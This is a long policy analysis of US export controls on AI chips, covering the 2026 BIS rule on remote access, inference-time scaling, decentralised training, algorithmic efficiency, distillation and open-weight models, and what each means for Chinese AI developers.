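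Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and officials can infer it when someone has deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one, but it still needs a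 licence to use the new chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

Japan is not one of the five countries, but a deal like Tencent's would still need a licence, because the rule on data centres applies worldwide. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the size of the limit and the way BIS adds up linked sites, either of which could still change.

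### What 12 million TPP can do

The H100's exact TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These chips would fill 95 eight-chip servers and draw just under one megawatt before cooling. Nvidia's average chip of 2026 has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, so a customer using it would reach the limit at about 194 chips. That is fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks hold.

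A cluster of this size can train a capable model, but not a leading one. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100 hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1. If 758 H100s worked as efficiently as the original clusters, the training times would be:

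| Model | Chip-hours | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | About 5 months |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 30.8 million | About 4.6 years |

Both models are now old, and leading developers have far more hardware. Epoch AI attributed 660,000 H100-equivalents to xAI, about 870 times the limit. A Chinese company that stays below the limit could still run experiments, adapt existing models or serve customers. If one copy of a 600-billion-weight model needs 16 H100s, a cluster just under the limit could run 47 copies, each answering many users at once.

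The limit applies to computing power at any one time, not to the total a customer uses over months or years, so a customer could train models like DeepSeek-V3 one after another. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. This would resemble the clusters of the 1990s, except that separate sites are much harder to combine for training than machines in one building. The sites would work well for serving users, since each can answer questions independently.

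A fixed limit also gets stricter over time, as the cap on key length did, because it allows the same amount of computing each year while American developers' computing clusters grow.

### Whether BIS can control access itself

The rule depends on a chip being exported or transferred, and BIS describes it as covering overseas data centres. But a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, so renting it to a Chinese customer appears to need no licence under this rule. The US government has more direct power over an operator in Virginia than over one abroad, though. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

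The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to an item as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to Johnson, the department cited its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the November rule.

An explicit power would also make the controls harder to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". A data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably argue that it did nothing wrong by renting out its chips. BIS's case is stronger for chips that change hands after the rule took effect than for those already installed.

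### Finding out who the customer is

The licence requirement is useful only if providers know whom they are serving. The company in the Malaysian hard-drive case first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, The Wall Street Journal reported. When Nvidia and its sellers began checking customers there more strictly, the company registered a new one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore parent. A provider that checked only the name on the contract would have thought the customer was Malaysian.

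Under the new rule the provider also has to check the customer's ultimate parent, but some offshore registries don't list it. Another warning sign is a new company with no products and few staff, which has little obvious use for thousands of chips. The provider can ask who pays the bills and check where the engineers log in, although they can disguise their location. It can also repeat these checks every month, whereas a chip seller may never see the buyer again after delivery.

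A dishonest provider is a harder problem than a dishonest customer. Officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company, of helping to divert chips to China. BIS has no staff inside foreign data centres and can't order a foreign provider to disconnect a customer as easily as it could order an American one. Its main threat is to cut off the provider's supply of new chips. This should work well on a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well on one that set up a single cluster for one Chinese customer and expects to close when the contract ends.

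Checking customers' work would also raise privacy objections. Banks, hospitals and rival AI developers rent computers on the understanding that the provider won't read their data. Most of the rule doesn't require providers to read it, because ownership and the number of chips are matters of record. The exemption for recommender systems is more difficult, because ByteDance can rent chips to choose TikTok videos and could use the same chips to train a language model. The provider could rely on ByteDance's word, look for differences in how the chips exchange data, or inspect the program. Since the H100, Nvidia has also offered encryption that prevents the provider from reading customers' work even while it is running.

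### Rented chips and copied programs

Rented computing crosses borders as easily as encryption software did. But unlike someone who downloaded PGP and never needed its author again, a renter depends on the chip's owner for continued access. The owner can disconnect them, just as Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026.

But a customer who has finished training a model can download it, and nobody can then recall the result.

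| | Encryption program | Rented chips | Model trained on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see who is using it? | No, once someone has copied it | Partly, from contracts, payments and logins | No, once the customer has downloaded it |
| Can the supplier stop the use later? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the user make more of it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Even a customer cut off in the middle of training could download the latest saved copy of its partly trained weights and continue elsewhere, since developers regularly save copies in case a machine fails. It would lose time and have to find other chips, which are scarce.

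Controls on renting chips are most useful before and during training. They still matter afterwards, because developers often replace their best models and need compute for each new one. A Chinese company that trained a model in Jakarta in 2025 still has that model, but the model does little to help the company train a competitive successor.

### Early assessments

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

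Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that renting chips abroad has been very important to at least one leading Chinese developer.

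However, the forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access. Under the rule, Moonshot can still rent chips below the limit, and above it where BIS grants a licence. Any current provider above the limit must obtain its licence by mid-February. Moonshot could also look for chips inside China, but it would have to compete with everyone else who had been renting abroad.

Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed attributes this risk to export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Even if the estimate proves correct, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the rule on renting caused.

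## Inference-time scaling and distributed training

Until about 2024, developers built leading models in one long training run on thousands of the best chips in one place, and officials designed the chip controls around that method. Developers now also improve a model's answers by running more computation each time someone uses it. Several groups have also trained models on chips in different locations connected over the internet. Both changes make a single large cluster less essential without reducing the need for chips.

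### Spending more compute on an answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Producing one token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Inference-time scaling means having the model generate more tokens for the same task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this: a single long chain of reasoning, many complete attempts, and a search over partial answers.

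A model using a long chain of thought works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this approach widely known.

In repeated sampling, the model tries the problem many times, and a program picks the most common answer or checks each one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

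1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. Real chances are lower because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer, for instance by testing a computer program.

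In a search, the model compares unfinished answers and continues the promising ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Without searching, its final model was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When it searched ahead before each move, it was rated 5,185, far above any human.

Teams of agents can combine these methods. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, and use the results to decide what to do next. Several copies of an agent can divide a project or check one another's work, and each copy uses tokens.

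### How much the extra compute buys

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the accuracy of 19 models against the average number of operations they used per question. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points, until accuracy levelled off at a point that depended on the task. On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH500, accuracy levelled off below 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which an H100 at full speed could do in about five seconds. But each point on these curves was a different model, so the curves do not show how much one model would gain from more compute.

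The UK's AI Security Institute tested the effect of inference compute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models between ten and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it allowed 5 million tokens instead of the usual 64,000. Models could submit multiple answers, and in half of the trials they were told whether each one was right.

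Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, advanced mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual inference budgets. The institute also saw large gains on hacking tests, but weaker ones on some other benchmarks. Dividing the budget among separate attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in which each action changes the computer the model is working on. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets than older ones did, so extra inference compute seems to add to the benefits of better training more than it replaces them.

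Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute for inference can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He suggests that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might match one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. By the estimate he cites, those four tenfold increases would be equivalent to between 81 (3<sup>4</sup>) and 10,000 (10<sup>4</sup>) times as much pre-training, a range that includes the 1,000-fold difference between the two models. But he says that performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases, so the last of the four might add little.

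### Why this weakens controls on training

A company that can't assemble a huge training cluster can make up part of the difference by using more computation when it runs the model. It can spread this work across scattered sites, because chips serving different users don't need to exchange data. Ord therefore expects export controls, monitoring of data centres and checks on cloud customers to become less effective. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the shift to inference makes China's fragmented computing infrastructure more valuable.

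Inference also puts different demands on a chip. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model uses 600 billion weights for every token, stored at one byte each, and runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second and does about 1,000 trillion operations a second. The time per token is then:

- Memory: 600 gigabytes / 4,000 gigabytes per second = 0.15 seconds
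- Arithmetic: 1.2 trillion operations / 1,000 trillion per second = 0.0012 seconds

Reading the weights takes 125 times as long as the arithmetic. A model this large needs several chips, but adding chips shortens both times by the same factor. An operator can narrow the gap by serving many users at once, since the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. Even so, a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed, such as Nvidia's H20, can do well at inference while staying below the American performance limits.

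Inference has become part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that inference chips have become critical to developing leading models because developers use this technique and also use models to write training data for other models.

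Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that generating the attempts takes more chip time than updating the weights, because memory is the bottleneck. The chips that generate attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for each update. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, using more than 800 machines across the internet. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

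### Why this strengthens controls on total compute

When each task uses more compute, the same chips can complete fewer tasks. Suppose a company has 750 H100s, about as many as a Chinese customer can rent without a licence under the November 2026 rule. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second in total and each agent writes 50, the company can run 15,000 agents at once (750 × 1,000 / 50). The table shows what happens if the company raises its budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task, using either one agent for longer or a team of ten.

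| | 1 million tokens, one agent | 10 million tokens, one agent | 10 million tokens, team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Tasks under way at once | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Time per task | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| Tasks finished per day | 64,800 | 6,480 | 6,480 |

Either way, the company finishes a tenth as many tasks. The single agent would probably do worse than the table shows, because the chip has to keep the agent's earlier tokens in memory, which leaves less room for other agents. But the cost of a given result has been falling quickly, which offsets some of the loss.

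A developer that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies. Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the developer can run only a hundredth as many. He concludes that stealing a model's weights would become less worthwhile, since the thief would still have to pay to run it. A copy of PGP, by contrast, cost its user almost nothing to run, however many messages they encrypted.

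Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 report on governing compute, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that inference-time scaling exists alongside scaling up training rather than replacing it. Larger models tend to be better at step-by-step reasoning, and spending more compute on each user raises the total a company needs. On this view, a Chinese developer short of chips is at a disadvantage both in training its model and in serving it.

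The shortage matters more when a developer has more tasks. A developer with a tenth as many chips as a rival and the same number of tasks can use only a tenth as much compute on each. But it can still give a few tasks as much compute as the rival would. Limits on total compute therefore hold back a company with millions of users, or a developer running thousands of research agents, more than a weapons laboratory with a dozen difficult questions. Ord sees the same danger with stolen models, because a thief who cares about only a few tasks can use a lot of compute on each.

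### What distant chips have to tell each other

Training is harder to spread out than inference. In the most common method, data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data. The group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the best small change to each weight. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before continuing.

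Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet links typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, with delays more than a thousand times as long as those in a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, exchanging one set of 32-bit gradients over a typical 60-megabit-a-second home connection would take about eight days. Training required about 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years at that rate.

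Researchers have found two main ways to reduce this traffic. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change to its weights, with a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send by using fewer bits for each number or by leaving out small changes, which they save and add to a later message.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these methods to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to show which weight it belonged to. Compared with sending a 32-bit number for every weight, the message was smaller by a factor of

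(4,096 / 64) × (32 / 14) ≈ 146

Sending it every 30 steps instead of every step reduced total traffic about 4,400-fold. Participants spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research split the model itself, so that each machine held only some of its layers. This let people join with consumer GPUs too small to hold the whole model. Intermediate results had to pass constantly between machines, but the researchers compressed them about 100-fold. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

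### The gap from the frontier

Covenant-72B was the largest training run over the internet when its developers described it in March 2026. A standard estimate of training compute counts six operations per weight per training token, so training the model's 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023.

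Ordinary clusters can do much more. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. It planned to finish in about three months using 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) reported that the run was going "almost boringly well".

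| Training run | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Marin | 792 chips in 11 racks | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Largest models of 2025 | Large companies' data centres | Roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The figure for the largest models is an estimate based on Epoch AI's finding that they used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs conducted over the internet. Epoch AI also found that compute for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for the largest models had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips this decade.

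Adding sites also wastes compute. Training at eight sites with DiLoCo gives about the same result as training at one site with two-thirds of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

### Joining a company's own data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects like Covenant-72B from large companies that link their own data centres. The companies have far more chips and can pay for fast private connections. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it got at one site. Lockwood writes in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its Gemini models across several sites.

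This matters more for export controls than the volunteer projects do. A Chinese company with chips in several cities no longer needs to move them into one building to train a large model. The same methods could also weaken the new American limit on rented chips. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and combine them for training. If spreading the work lost a third of the compute, as happens with DiLoCo across eight sites, the company would have the equivalent of about 4,700 H100s in one place. It could then train a model like the largest Llama 3.1 in about nine months, instead of 4.6 years with a single cluster at the limit.

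A company that split a training run across ten cloud providers, using 700 chips from each, might break BIS's rule on linked data centres, but each provider might know only about its own 700 chips. To detect the run, BIS would need to compare customer records across providers, probably in several countries. The company would still need 7,000 chips in total, and controls on exports to those providers could make that many hard to find.

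### Comparison with the supercomputer clusters

In the 1990s, slow networks limited clusters of ordinary computers to work that divided easily. Low-communication training reduces this dependence on fast networks, so a rule that assumes training a large model requires a single site or a very fast network will probably fail.

Covenant-72B's participants, though, were expected to have at least eight B200s each rather than office computers, and the United States restricts exports of that chip to China. Linking such chips over the internet makes existing ones more useful but doesn't add to the supply.

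The Pluralis project is closer to the old clusters because it relied mainly on consumer GPUs. But matching the largest models of 2025 would take about 19,000 times as much compute. At the same efficiency, that would require roughly six million machines running for 40 days, and the efficiency lost by adding so many sites would raise the number.

Enough gaming computers exist to train a frontier model, but nobody has organised volunteers on that scale for AI. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, whose participants lend their computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, or 4% of what the largest models of 2025 needed. Paying participants, as Bitcoin does, might attract more machines. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion and thinks the same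 money could pay for a data centre able to train a frontier model. But Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so a network of that size would have to buy AI chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

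## Efficiency gains, distillation and open-weight models

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, while linking scattered chips does not. Most of these methods are ideas or programs that cross borders easily. A developer can also skip much of the work by training on a stronger model's answers or by downloading a finished model.

### Getting the same result from less compute

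Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of training to two kinds of progress. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Together they cut the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

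A Chinese developer needs newer chips to benefit from better hardware, and export controls are meant to keep it from getting them. It can still learn about better algorithms from papers, published code and engineers who change jobs.

DeepSeek reduced the computation and memory needed for its V3 model in several ways. V3 is a "mixture of experts": its 671 billion weights form many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token uses about 37 billion weights, so it takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all the weights would. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and compressed the data that the model keeps in memory about earlier tokens.

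Another saving responded directly to American policy. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers had the chips exchange data while they were calculating, so the slow connections delayed them less.

Training DeepSeek's V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The model used about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which was five months older, and did at least as well on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The often-quoted $5.6 million is only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final run at $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

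### How fast costs are falling

Estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ partly because they measure different things. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) quotes the usual figure for training, which other researchers derived from hundreds of past language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), reconstructs much of the same history from experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of different years. Epoch AI studied the cost of using a model rather than training it, working out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. Roodman and Bye summarise its results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026).

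| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual figure, quoted by Barnett | Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | About 3-fold | Most gains from reinforcement learning |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | Anything after 2023 |
| Patel and Han | Compute to train a small model to a fixed level, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | Unpublished methods and data |
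| Roodman and Bye | Price of running a model at a fixed test score | 13-fold | The cost of training |

The 13-fold figure is an average over skills and years. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices may also fall because companies accept losses to win customers, so not all of the 13-fold fall comes from better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a wider range of estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

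Log-perplexity measures the quality of a pre-trained model rather than its cost. It is low if the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. In November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, using some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

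OpenAI may also have used more compute, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pre-training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

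Still, the METR analysis matters for export controls. If much of the recent gain comes from methods that OpenAI keeps secret, Chinese developers cannot simply copy them, and the public rates in the table understate how fast the leaders are improving.

### Why efficiency helps the leader too

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys a better model, so the developers who spend the most can reach higher performance than before.

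They illustrate this with a large AI company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one first, then the mid-sized company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to abilities that the other two can't afford.

This argument depends on better performance still being possible. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute gains almost nothing at that task. Developers with less compute catch up when performance has such a ceiling, but even a small lead can be worth a lot when developers compete directly, as in financial trading.

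In practice, leading companies have increased their budgets faster than others have. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends favour the performance effect. But Pilz and colleagues wrote before DeepSeek published V3's methods and weights, which gave smaller developers much of what the American leaders were withholding.

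### How long a follower needs

The access effect can be put as a formula. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of e each year. (This e is not the mathematical constant in the earlier formula for chip yield.) After t years, the follower's compute goes e<sup>t</sup> times as far as it does today. It reaches the leader's present level when e<sup>t</sup> = k, which gives

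t = ln k / ln e

The table uses 2.1 and 3 for e, from the training estimates above, and a faster rate of 5, from Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which puts improvements in algorithms at around 400% a year.

| Follower and leader | k | Years if e = 2.1 | Years if e = 3 | Years if e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute | 10 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
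| Huawei's Horinger data centre and the world's largest | 14 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Huawei's chip output in 2026 and Nvidia's | 26 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute | 100 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| A Chinese customer at the US limit on rented chips and xAI | 870 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the Horinger site's capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison of two sites doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries.

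Tighter controls add less and less delay. If efficiency triples each year, cutting a follower's compute to a tenth delays it by 2.1 years. Cutting it to a hundredth, which is far harder, adds only another 2.1 years. The 13-fold fall in running costs doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't measure training efficiency. By the same formula, though, in 1.8 years a user with a hundredth of someone else's budget could afford the same amount of work at today's level of capability.

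The formula gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, but the leader will have advanced by then. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, according to Epoch AI, while the follower's compute stays the same. If k is 14 and efficiency triples each year, the follower reaches the leader's current level after 2.4 years. By then the leader has 28 times as much compute as it started with, so the compute gap has widened from 14-fold to about 390-fold.

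If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, the gap would stay at 14-fold. Each developer's combined gain from hardware and methods would be 12-fold a year. The follower would never catch up, but its 14-fold shortage of chips would keep it only about 13 months behind (ln 14 / ln 12 = 1.06 years).

All these figures are based on two doubtful assumptions, that the follower gets every improvement immediately and that it benefits from each one as much as the leader does.

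### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better methods help small and large developers equally. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change of basic design, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain, much less than the 21.7-fold gain they calculated by multiplying the separate effects.

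The change of design was the exception, because its advantage grew with scale. Nearly all of today's language models are Transformers, a design from 2017. Compared with the older LSTM design, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated a 352-fold saving. They estimated the total saving from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold for those budgets, but under 100-fold for very small models. They conclude that the largest developers have gained the most from better algorithms. They also conclude that limits on compute may slow the discovery of new algorithms, because researchers can't tell on a small computer which ideas will work on a large one.

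Their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The result also matters less for China's leading companies than it may seem, because DeepSeek's V3 training run was about 250 times as large as the study's 2023 budget, and the Transformer's advantage is large at that scale. These companies are more likely to miss out on future methods that help only at sizes they can't reach.

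Patel and Han found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. Anyone can copy public collections of training text, so this part of the progress is available in China too. But they think larger models depend less on carefully chosen data. They also argue that research on models has mainly helped by making huge training runs possible, because it prevents calculations from going wrong and memory from running out. A developer without a huge cluster gains little from that.

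Barnett, by contrast, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much compute went into the research paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more than eight H100s. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight much older chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI development, so he had no obvious reason to understate what limits on compute can do.

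His figures are probably too low, though, because they exclude failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private research of companies like OpenAI. Sastry and colleagues point out that more compute lets researchers try more ideas, and most of these never appear in a paper. The compute used to develop published innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, more than a Chinese customer can now rent abroad without a licence.

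The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A small team can have a good idea, as the Transformer's inventors did, but it takes a large cluster to find out how good the idea is and to benefit fully from it. When leading developers still published their best ideas, a follower could wait for someone else to do the expensive testing. Secrecy at the leading companies now makes that harder, unless another developer with a large cluster publishes its methods.

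### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn that too, so it benefits from the teacher's reinforcement learning without repeating all the trial and error.

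DeepSeek distilled its own R1, a reasoning model that it built from V3 and released in January 2025, into six smaller models that Meta and Alibaba had already pre-trained. The six had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples. If the average example was 5,000 tokens long, training the largest of the six on every example once would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 1/2,000 of what it took to train V3. At $10 per million tokens, buying that much text from a commercial model would cost $40,000.

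Chip controls don't cover distillation, because the buyer receives only text. The model's owner can limit it by closing accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, capping how much each customer buys, or hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 by showing users only a summary. But customers can spread their questions across many accounts in many countries, and the owner can't tell from a single answer whether the customer wants to read it or train on it.

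In distillation, the student model still depends on others, because someone has to pre-train it and build the teacher model whose answers it copies. A student can match its teacher on the kinds of problem in the examples and be much worse at others. Distillation alone therefore helps a developer follow closely but not overtake, and the developer needs a new teacher for each generation. If the teacher is an open-weight model, though, nobody can withdraw it.

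### Open weights

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues describe the spread of published weights as irreversible. Ball adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards, often with very little compute. In June 2026 the United States tried to license exports of two Anthropic models. This was feasible only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights.

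In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over six hours. Running the model is harder because just holding the weights takes the memory of 35 H100s, which means at least five eight-chip servers. A university or a medium-sized company could rent that many, but few people could run the model at home.

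Smaller open-weight models can run on home computers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer GPU were no more than a year behind the leading models on several general tests. Larger open-weight models should be even closer to the leading models, since they don't have to fit on one chip.

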